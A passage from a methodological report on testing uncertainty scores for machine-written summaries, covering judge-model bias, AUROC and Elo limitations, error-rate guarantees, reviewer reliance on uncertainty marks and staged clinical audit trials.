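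Averaging over judges therefore does not remove a bias they share. If four judges all made the same mistakes as the length-biased measure in the earlier example, each would give length an AUROC of 0.71 instead of 0.50, and the average would also be 0.71, with a standard deviation of zero. Judges from the same model family are more likely to share mistakes, and 11 of the 16 judge set-ups in the study were versions of Llama 3. Llama 3 models had also written many of the answers.

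Averaging AUROCs does not undo the shrinkage from random errors either. Suppose that 10% of summaries are bad and three judges each mislabel 10% at random, independently of each other. A true AUROC of 0.80 then measures as 0.65 against each judge's labels, and the average is the same. If the evaluator takes a majority vote on each summary, only 2.8% of the labels are wrong and the AUROC is 0.74. This advantage shrinks as the judges' errors become more alike. Evaluators can reasonably use the vote for the main result and report each judge's AUROC beside it, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on the judge.

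Every prompt in the average also has to suit the task. One prompt in the study had the judge decide whether an answer meant the same as the expected answer. On a writing task with many acceptable texts, only the largest judges with a modified prompt produced estimator rankings that correlated with the exact results. Good summaries of the same document can differ just as much, so a prompt that requires a summary to match the reference's meaning would produce false alarms, the most damaging errors. Each judge and prompt should pass the comparison with human labels before it is included in the average.

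Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest excluding questions on which the judges disagree most. They inspected 15 such questions from TriviaQA, and most had faulty reference answers. One question asked for an actor, but its accepted answers included several names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. With summaries, disagreement may instead mean that an error is subtle. Excluding those cases would make the test easier than real use, so it is better to have people label them.

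The judging itself is affordable. The whole study used fewer than 40 million tokens, which cost about $40. Ten judgements on each of 2,000 summaries of 50,000-token patient records would use a billion tokens and cost about $1,000 at the same price per token.

### Tasks with exact answers

Another way to avoid unreliable labels is to use tasks that a program can check. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with automatic tests, and COLLIE, a dataset of writing tasks with formal constraints. Amit and colleagues built SALT, a benchmark whose tasks each have a long output and only one right answer. Its six main tasks include multiplying matrices, translating DNA sequences, predicting a program's output and listing every word of a given category in a passage.

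These tasks remove label noise because each has one right answer, but a summary can be written in many acceptable ways. The word-listing task comes closest to summarization, because it requires finding information in a passage and leaving nothing out. However, SALT compares items by position, which is sensible for a matrix but would be a strange way to grade a summary. If the right list is "cat, dog, horse" and a model writes "cat, horse", then "horse" counts as wrong.

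The evidence that rankings carry over from one task to another is weak. Amit and colleagues compared the ranking of confidence scores on SALT with the rankings on two established benchmarks. When they scored whole lines of output, the AUROC rankings on SALT and AIME, a set of competition maths problems, had a rank correlation of 0.68. Agreement with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, was weak. They did not test summaries. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that different tasks favoured different estimators, which is a good reason not to choose an estimator for summaries from its results on code.

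An evaluator can bring some of this exactness to summaries by generating the documents. A program could write 1,000 ferry notices with random repair times and bus routes, ask for summaries that state the repair time, and check that number in each summary. The labels would be nearly free of noise, and no model could have seen the notices in training. But this test mainly covers wrong numbers, and artificial notices may be easier to summarize than real records, so it can supplement human labels but not replace them.

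### Unusual and altered inputs

Two further tests require no quality labels. In the first, the evaluator checks whether uncertainty is higher on inputs that should be unfamiliar or impossible for the model, such as questions that the accompanying text does not answer. In the second, the evaluator damages an input by increasing amounts and checks whether uncertainty rises too. Ielanskyi and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the words in a passage and, for each passage, calculated the rank correlation between that share and the uncertainty score. For example, scores of 1.0, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.9 at 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% shuffling give a correlation of 0.8.

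Neither test can replace measuring summary quality. The distance scores discussed earlier did well on the first kind of test but were poor predictors of summary quality for familiar articles. A model can summarize an unusual document faithfully and still get a dose wrong when summarizing a familiar one.

Damaging a document does not always make its summary worse, either. If someone deletes the mention of the free bus from the ferry notice, a summary that leaves it out is still faithful, and a higher uncertainty score would be a false alarm. Altered inputs also produced an unusual ranking of estimators. Dividing by length made estimates worse in almost every other setting but improved them here, and answer length very strongly predicted the damage.

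Altered documents are more useful for finding specific faults. An evaluator could insert a second, contradictory repair time into the notice and see whether the summary's estimated uncertainty increases. If it doesn't, the estimator probably misses contradictions in real documents too. An increase shows only that the estimator responds to an obvious contradiction.

### Elo ratings

Studies with many models and datasets produce large tables in which almost any method wins somewhere. Ielanskyi and colleagues condense them with the Elo system, originally designed for rating chess players. Every estimator starts at 1,000 points. At each step, the software picks a random experiment and two random estimators, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. If R_A and R_B are their ratings, the expected result for A is

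E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

and A's rating changes by 2 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. In a first game between equals, E is 0.5, so the winner moves to 1,001 and the loser to 999. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1.

The method can combine studies that tested different sets of estimators, provided the sets overlap. But it ignores how much better one estimator is than another. Three estimators with AUROCs of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51 on every dataset would get the same ratings as three with 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60. An estimator can therefore get a high rating even when all the estimators tested are poor.

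Ielanskyi and colleagues include random scores among the estimators they compare, which helps somewhat. On base models, the random scores were rated highly, which showed that the real estimators did badly. On large test sets, however, an estimator with an AUROC of only 0.53 will nearly always beat random scores and look far better than them.

Ignoring margins can also favour the wrong estimator. If A beats B by 0.01 on seven datasets and loses by 0.20 on three, A's rating settles about 147 points higher, even though B's average AUROC is 0.053 higher. Adding weak estimators raises the others' ratings, because the average stays at 1,000. The software played 100,000 games, but the study lists only 26 combinations of model and dataset. The variation it reports comes from the last 1,000 steps, so it shows whether the ratings have settled but not how much they would change with other datasets.

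None of the 26 combinations involved summaries. An organisation that wants to check summaries needs the AUROC or PRR measured on summaries, with confidence intervals, and an Elo rating adds little to these.

### What to fix in advance and what to publish

The best protection against selective reporting is to write down the main decisions before calculating any results, and to date the document or post it publicly.

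| Decision | What to record |
|---|---|
| Quality measure | The primary measure, its comparison text, the judge's version and exact prompt, and the rule for combining sentence labels |
| Threshold | The cut-off for a bad summary, or the formula and range of rejection rates for PRR |
| Baselines | Random order, word count, sequence probability and any existing method to beat |
| Data split | The number of documents, how they divide into tuning and test sets, and the grounds for excluding any |
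| Hyperparameters | The temperature, number of samples and similarity function, or the list of values to try on the tuning set |
| Comparison | The main pair of estimators, the smallest difference that would matter and the method for the confidence interval |

All summaries of one document should be in the same part of the data split. Otherwise, an estimator that learns from examples could recognise the document instead of detecting the error. Baselines should get the same tuning as the proposed method, because a comparison between the best of twenty versions and one untuned baseline reflects the extra tuning as well as the method's quality.

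The plan should also name one version of the uncertainty score to use for all the statistics. Amit and colleagues report each statistic with the calibration method that suits it best. Sorting scores into bins gave them the lowest calibration error but harmed the ranking, so a user may not be able to get both the reported calibration and AUROC from the same score.

An evaluator may discover partway through a study that the planned measure is flawed, for example because the judge penalises every summary with a date in it. The evaluator should then change the measure, report the results under both versions and explain the change. If the new measure alters the conclusion, the evaluator should confirm the new conclusion on summaries that were not used to find the flaw.

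The published results should include every estimator, measure and setting that the researchers tried, including the ones that failed. Readers also need the number of bad summaries, the confidence intervals, the rejection curves and the judge's agreement with people. The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per summary, containing its length, its document's identifier, every uncertainty score and every quality grade. With that file, anyone can change the threshold, run a paired bootstrap or look for a length effect. Hospitals and banks that cannot release their documents may still be able to release these numbers.

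## Testing the score where people review summaries

Organisations use uncertainty scores to help reviewers find more bad summaries in the time available. A high AUROC or PRR doesn't guarantee this, because the number found also depends on how many summaries the reviewers can read, how often they notice errors, and whether the scores change how carefully they read. He and colleagues give human review as a reason for estimating uncertainty, but they didn't test any reviewers.

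### What reviewers can catch with a fixed budget

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 summaries, 50 of them bad, and its staff have time to read 200. If they choose at random, they will open about 10 of the bad ones. How much an estimator improves on this depends on the distribution of its scores. A common assumption is that the scores of good and bad summaries follow two normal curves with the same variance. With an AUROC of 0.75, the means of the curves are then

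d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.95

standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. To select 200 summaries, the clinic has to set the cut-off 0.90 standard deviations above the mean for good summaries. About 18% of the good summaries and 52% of the bad ones lie above it, which makes 174 good and 26 bad. The other 24 bad summaries go out among the 800 that nobody reads. The error rate among unread summaries is therefore 3%, compared with 5% under random review.

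Staff would have to read about 640 summaries to catch 45 of the 50 with this estimator. They would need an estimator with an AUROC of about 0.945 to catch that many by reading only 200.

Two estimators with the same AUROC can also perform very differently at the budget in use. Suppose estimator A ranks 25 of the bad summaries first and the rest in random order, while estimator B ranks half of the good summaries last and the rest in random order. Both have an AUROC of 0.75 and a running-total PRR of 0.50, as does the estimator with normal scores. The table shows how many bad summaries staff would open on average with each estimator.

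| Summaries read | Random choice | Normal scores | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 17 | 27 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 26 | 29 | 19 |
| 525 | 26 | 42 | 38 | 50 |

Of the three estimators, B is the best for a clinic that can read just over half its summaries and the worst for one that can read a fifth. AUROC and PRR average over all rejection rates, including many that the clinic will never use, so a test should also report the share of bad summaries caught when the clinic reads as many as it plans to. This catch rate needs a confidence interval too. If a test set has 50 bad summaries and the estimator places 26 of them in the most uncertain fifth, the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 66%.

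*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* measured a real review queue in this way, although it used language models as proofreaders rather than an uncertainty estimator. A single prompt flagged 192 of 1,000 radiology reports for human review, and 6.3% of the flags were correct. A version that first extracted the relevant text and then double-checked each flag left 88 reports for review, with 15.9% of flags correct. Each version found 12 to 14 errors, so reviewers had to open about 6 reports per error with the second version, down from about 16 with the first. These figures don't measure how many errors the unreviewed reports contained.

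Staff can also open a bad summary and miss the error. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, two groups of radiology residents found 51.6% and 53.1% of the errors in a test set, while more senior radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%. At those rates, the clinic's staff would notice the error in 13 to 24 of the 26 bad summaries they opened.

### Weighing missed errors against reading time

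With R as the effort of reading a summary and C as the harm of missing a bad one, the total cost of a review policy is

Cost = R × (summaries read) + C × (bad summaries missed).

Reading one more summary lowers this cost if the probability that it is bad is above R/C. With normal scores, 13% of the 200 summaries are bad, but the probability near the cut-off is only about 7%, so the average for the whole queue is too high to use for this decision. Reading beyond the 200th summary is worthwhile if C is more than about 14 times R.

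At the 1% threshold from the earlier example, where reading took three minutes and a missed error wasted five hours, staff should read about 900 of the 1,000 summaries, so the estimator would let them skip only the last 100. If reviewers notice only a share r of errors, the condition for reading becomes r × p × C > R, so halving that share has the same effect on the decision as halving the harm. Reviewers may then do better to read fewer summaries more carefully.

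### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Instead of fixing the number of summaries to read, an organisation can fix the error rate it will accept among those it delivers unread. It can't simply pick the threshold with a low enough error rate in a test, because that rate may be low by luck. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add a safety margin. Applied to summaries, their method has four steps:

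1. Label a calibration set of summaries as good or bad and record their uncertainty scores.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the n summaries that the system would deliver and the k bad ones among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
4. Choose the highest threshold with a bound no greater than the target α. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

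The simpler of their two bounds comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

Upper bound = k/n + √(log(1/γ) / (2n)),

where γ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. The other, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the highest error rate at which k or fewer bad summaries would still occur with probability γ. If the system would deliver 300 calibration summaries and 6 of them are bad, the observed rate is 2%. With γ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound is 9.1% and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 3.9%, so only the second would allow this threshold for a target of 5%.

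Strict error targets require many labels. Even if none of the delivered summaries is bad, the Clopper–Pearson bound requires 59 labeled summaries to certify an error rate of 5%, and 299 to certify 1%. Hoeffding's bound requires 600 and about 15,000, respectively. Testing several thresholds also makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so Dong and Shinnou's proof divides the total risk δ by the number of thresholds K and sets γ = δ/K. With 20 thresholds and δ = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson requirement for the 5% target rises from 59 summaries to 117.

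The experiments skip this division and use γ = δ. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds in a set order and needs no correction. But fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first threshold that fails, and their published algorithm tests every threshold. So their proof doesn't cover the procedure they ran. An organisation that wants the guarantee should choose a short list of thresholds in advance and divide δ by its length.

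The experiments covered seven models and two question-answering datasets, with semantic entropy as the score. On TriviaQA with a 5% target, Hoeffding's bound gave no threshold for six of the models in any of 100 random splits of the data. The Clopper–Pearson bound usually gave one, and the system then answered between 24% and 72% of the questions, depending on the model. For Vicuna 13B on multiple-choice questions, 86 of the 100 splits gave no threshold, and in the other 14 the error rate averaged 5.5%, above the target. The guarantee is easy to misunderstand because it counts a run without a threshold as a success, so the thresholds that do appear can exceed the target error rate more often than δ suggests.

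The method also assumes that calibration and future data are exchangeable (drawn from the same mixture of cases) and that the model and its settings stay fixed. Several summaries of one confusing document would violate the independence that the bounds require. A fixed reading budget can also conflict with the guarantee. If staff always read the 200 most uncertain summaries, the threshold changes with every batch, so a guarantee for one particular threshold no longer applies. In the clinic example, reducing the error rate among unread summaries to 2% would require reading about 440, more than twice the budget.

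### A conformal method for summaries

Conformal prediction methods use labelled examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies them to extractive summaries. A language model rates the importance of every sentence in the document, and the system keeps the sentences rated above the threshold. With probability at least 1 − α, the summary contains at least a share β of the sentences that people or a labelling program marked as important.

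For each calibration document, the researchers find the highest threshold that still keeps the required share. With 100 documents and α = 0.1, they set the threshold to the tenth lowest of these 100 values. A new document's value is equally likely to have any rank among the 101, so the chance that it needs a lower threshold is 10/101, just under 10%. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets, and a particular set of 100 may do somewhat worse.

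The drawback is that the summaries are long. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, summaries of company earnings calls made with the best importance scores kept 63% of the sentences, although only 10% of the sentences in the calls were important.

Rewriting the extract makes it shorter and more readable, but the guarantee no longer holds. In a test on earnings calls, the target was for 80% of summaries to keep the required share of important content. When GPT-4o mini summarised the calls directly, only 55–70% of its summaries did so. Rewritten conformal extracts met the requirement more often than this, but less often than unedited extracts. GPT-4o mini also judged whether the important content had been kept, so any tendency to overlook certain content may have affected these results. The guarantee covers omissions but not false statements, which copying limits but rewriting can introduce.

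### What a faulty label leaves unprotected

Every guarantee of this kind covers only correctness as the calibration labels define it. In the TriviaQA experiments, an answer counted as correct if its similarity to the reference passed a cut-off of 0.6, so the 5% target limited answers that were dissimilar to the reference, but not necessarily answers that were false.

For summaries, the gap could be large. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether judge models notice missing information in clinical notes. They listed the facts in each consultation transcript, corrected a note to cover them, and then made flawed copies by removing, adding or altering one fact. Eight judge designs scored the flawed copy below the corrected note in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one was removed, where guessing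 would achieve 50%. When the judges saw one note at a time, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones.

Suppose a clinic calibrates a threshold with such a judge and certifies that at most 5% of delivered summaries are bad. If 3% contain a false statement, 10% omit an important fact and the judge detects only the false statements, the certificate is valid by the judge's labels although up to 13% of the summaries are bad. More generally, if the label detects a share s of the bad summaries below the threshold and raises no false alarms,

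True error rate ≤ α / s.

With s = 0.25 and α = 5%, the true rate could be as high as 20%. The clinic has to estimate s from summaries with low uncertainty scores, because those are the ones it will deliver. More calibration data cannot help, because its labels miss the same kinds of errors.

A different judging procedure can help detect omissions. Fox and colleagues had a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. This detected 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Combining both steps in one optimised prompt detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Most notes with omissions still went undetected, so a guarantee about omissions needs human labels for now.

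### Withholding, marking or saying less

With a single score for the whole summary, a system can only deliver or withhold all of it. Withholding a ten-sentence summary because of one doubtful claim also deprives the reader of nine sound sentences. Scoring each claim lets the system mark the doubtful one, delete it or make it less specific.

Marking uncertain passages saves reviewers reading only if errors are rare in the unmarked ones. For *SpanUQ*, five annotators checked 2,000 short passages from a model's answers against outside sources. Of the 291 passages with an uncertainty score of at least 0.5, 77.7% were wrong. Only 8.6% of the other 1,709 were wrong, but that group contained about 147 of the 373 errors. A reviewer who checked only passages scoring at least 0.5 would have missed 39% of the errors. *SpanUQ* attributes the missed errors to false claims that the model repeats in every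 sample.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, tested selective abstraction, which replaces doubtful claims with less specific ones. The model splits its text into claims and states its confidence in each. For a doubtful claim, it writes a series of less specific versions, and the system keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold. For example, "Repairs will take two weeks" might become "Repairs will take some time". The model then combines the chosen claims into a new text.

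To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues ask how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

Information = 1 − log(number of things the claim fits) / log(number of things of that type)

The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Across five models, selective abstraction gave readers fewer errors for the same amount of information than deleting doubtful claims did, lowering the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on other long answers.

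Goren and colleagues did not test summaries, which they say need their own measures of risk and information. A vaguer claim can be true and still useless, as when "5 mg twice a day" becomes "a regular dose". It may also hide an error, because a reviewer who sees "a regular dose" has no wrong number to notice. Since a summary's source is available, it would usually be safer to mark the dose and link it to the relevant line of the record. Less specific wording suits details that the reader does not act on.

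### How reviewers respond to uncertainty marks

No published study appears to have tested whether uncertainty marks help people find errors in clinical summaries. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of text and other kinds of assistance.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, prepare machine-written background material for a teammate. Each person worked on two texts and could check five statements in each. One version of the interface labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, U-Lens, listed specific doubtful points in order of priority, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to check it.

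| Average result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on correct statements, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements of the checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the difference in correct judgements was not. Better-targeted marks therefore saved time but did not clearly improve people's judgements. Both versions had marks, so the experiment can't show whether marks are better than no marks. It also used texts chosen to contain a fair number of errors, whereas a clinic's reviewers would see many summaries without errors. Six participants worried about fragmented reading or neglecting the rest of the text, and one admitted, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully".

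This neglect could cancel out the benefit of marks. Suppose reviewers find 60% of errors in unmarked summaries. With marks, they find 90% of the marked errors but only 40% of the others. If the estimator marks 61% of all errors, as in the *SpanUQ* check, reviewers find about 70% overall. If it marks only 30%, they find 55%, which is fewer than they would find without marks. At these detection rates, marks help only if the estimator marks more than 40% of all errors. The rates are invented, and a trial would have to measure the real ones.

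Larger experiments have mostly measured opinions. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do and Weisz, 2024) found that colouring phrases by factuality raised trust in the answers among 104 participants, which is desirable only if the answers are trustworthy. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found, in an experiment with 5,151 people, that confidence marks and source marks slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy answers seemed, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

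In interviews with eight people, Warren and colleagues found a possible reason why marks may mislead. Some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so no further check was necessary. A label such as "not checked against the record" would leave less room for this mistake than "high confidence".

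Showing people uncertainty information has had mixed effects on their behaviour. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that some types help people rely on a model appropriately and others do not. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested highlighting on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates, warns that such results may not generalise to other tasks. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones.

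Studies with clinicians tested other aids, and most found no time savings. In *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), a radiologist reviewed 100 machine-written reports, first with only the X-rays and two weeks later with the model's reasoning as well. The radiologist found errors in 8 reports the first time and in 11 the second, but the median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. The study had only one reviewer, who might have found more errors on a second look even without the reasoning.

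In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 machine-drafted reports. They rated the drafts highly, but review took as long as before because they were still responsible for every statement and had to verify each one. Under that requirement, an uncertainty score can't save reviewers time, although it may still direct their attention. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians were not statistically significantly faster at answering questions about patients with summaries than without them, yet 87.5% said the tool would improve their speed. A trial should therefore time reviewers instead of asking them whether they work faster.

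Other clinical evidence suggests that people may trust machine output too readily. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying 70% of machine-drafted content on average, and those with more trust verified less. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A low uncertainty score on a bad summary might have a similar effect, though these studies did not test that.

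Marks can also look reassuring on wrong answers. *HoT* (2025) tested a method that highlights the facts an answer relies on, and used a judge model to rate each highlight. The judge gave a high confidence rating to 73.0% of the highlights in wrong answers, only slightly less than the 79.2% in right answers. None of these experiments involved lawyers or financial analysts, whose documents and checking habits may differ from those of clinicians.

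### A staged trial

An organisation can introduce a score in stages to limit the harm a weak estimator does before anyone notices. In the first stage, the software scores live summaries but doesn't show anyone the scores. Staff review as usual, and separate annotators label summaries from the whole range of scores. Their labels show how many bad summaries the estimator would have placed within the review budget on the clinic's own documents. If the estimator doesn't clearly beat both random choice and a word count, the trial can stop here.

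The second stage compares review by score with random review. The clinic randomly assigns each batch of 1,000 summaries to one of the two methods, and reviewers read 200 from each batch without knowing how the software chose them. In the example with normal scores, 13% of the summaries chosen by score would be bad, compared with 5% of those chosen at random. If reviewers noticed every error, one batch per method would have about an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. The clinic would need more batches if there were fewer bad summaries or if reviewers were less attentive. It should record reading time as well as errors found.

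Testing marks within the text requires a separate experiment. Some reviewers read a summary with marks and others read it without, and the researchers know in advance where the errors are. The researchers should count the errors found in marked and unmarked passages separately, along with any correct statements that reviewers changed. If reviewers who see marks find fewer of the errors in unmarked passages than reviewers who see the same summary without marks, they are trusting the unmarked text too much. Each reviewer should read some summaries with marks and different ones without, in random order, so that practice doesn't favour one condition.

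Once staff read only the summaries selected by the score, they no longer see the errors it misses. The third stage therefore reserves some of the readings for random audits of summaries below the cut-off. In the clinic example, using 20 of the 200 readings for audits lowers the expected number of bad summaries caught only from 26 to about 25. But small audits give imprecise estimates. If 3 of 100 summaries audited over five batches are bad, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, or between 5 and 68 bad summaries among 800. After 50 batches with the same error rate, it would run from 2.0% to 4.3%. Software should mix the audited summaries into the normal queue unlabelled, because reviewers might otherwise skim them on the assumption that they are safe.

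Auditors also need a fixed definition of an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 clinical notes from three commercial products and found a verified failure in 31.3% of them. They then gave the same reviewing model the same candidate errors under different instructions, and it upheld 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Rewriting the audit instructions could therefore sharply raise or lower an organisation's measured error rate even if the summaries stay the same.

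A structured form makes audits easier to compare. The trial protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* has physicians record errors in seven categories, including omissions, unsupported content and contradictions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes omissions as harder to detect than invented facts. *For the record*, a review of speech-based documentation, explains that a reviewer has to recognise something that is absent. Auditors should therefore list the important facts in the record before reading the summary.

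Organisations should repeat the silent scoring and labelling whenever the model, prompt, summary length or document type changes. They can't reuse old labels, because those describe the old summaries. The share of summaries above the threshold gives an early warning without any labels. If it falls from 20% to 8% after an update, the new model may be making fewer errors, or it may be making the same errors with more confidence. Until people have labelled enough new summaries to tell which, staff should choose what to read at random. Organisations may not always know that a model has changed. None of the three products in *One note in three* gave its users a version number, so the random audits have to continue even when the supplier has announced no change.
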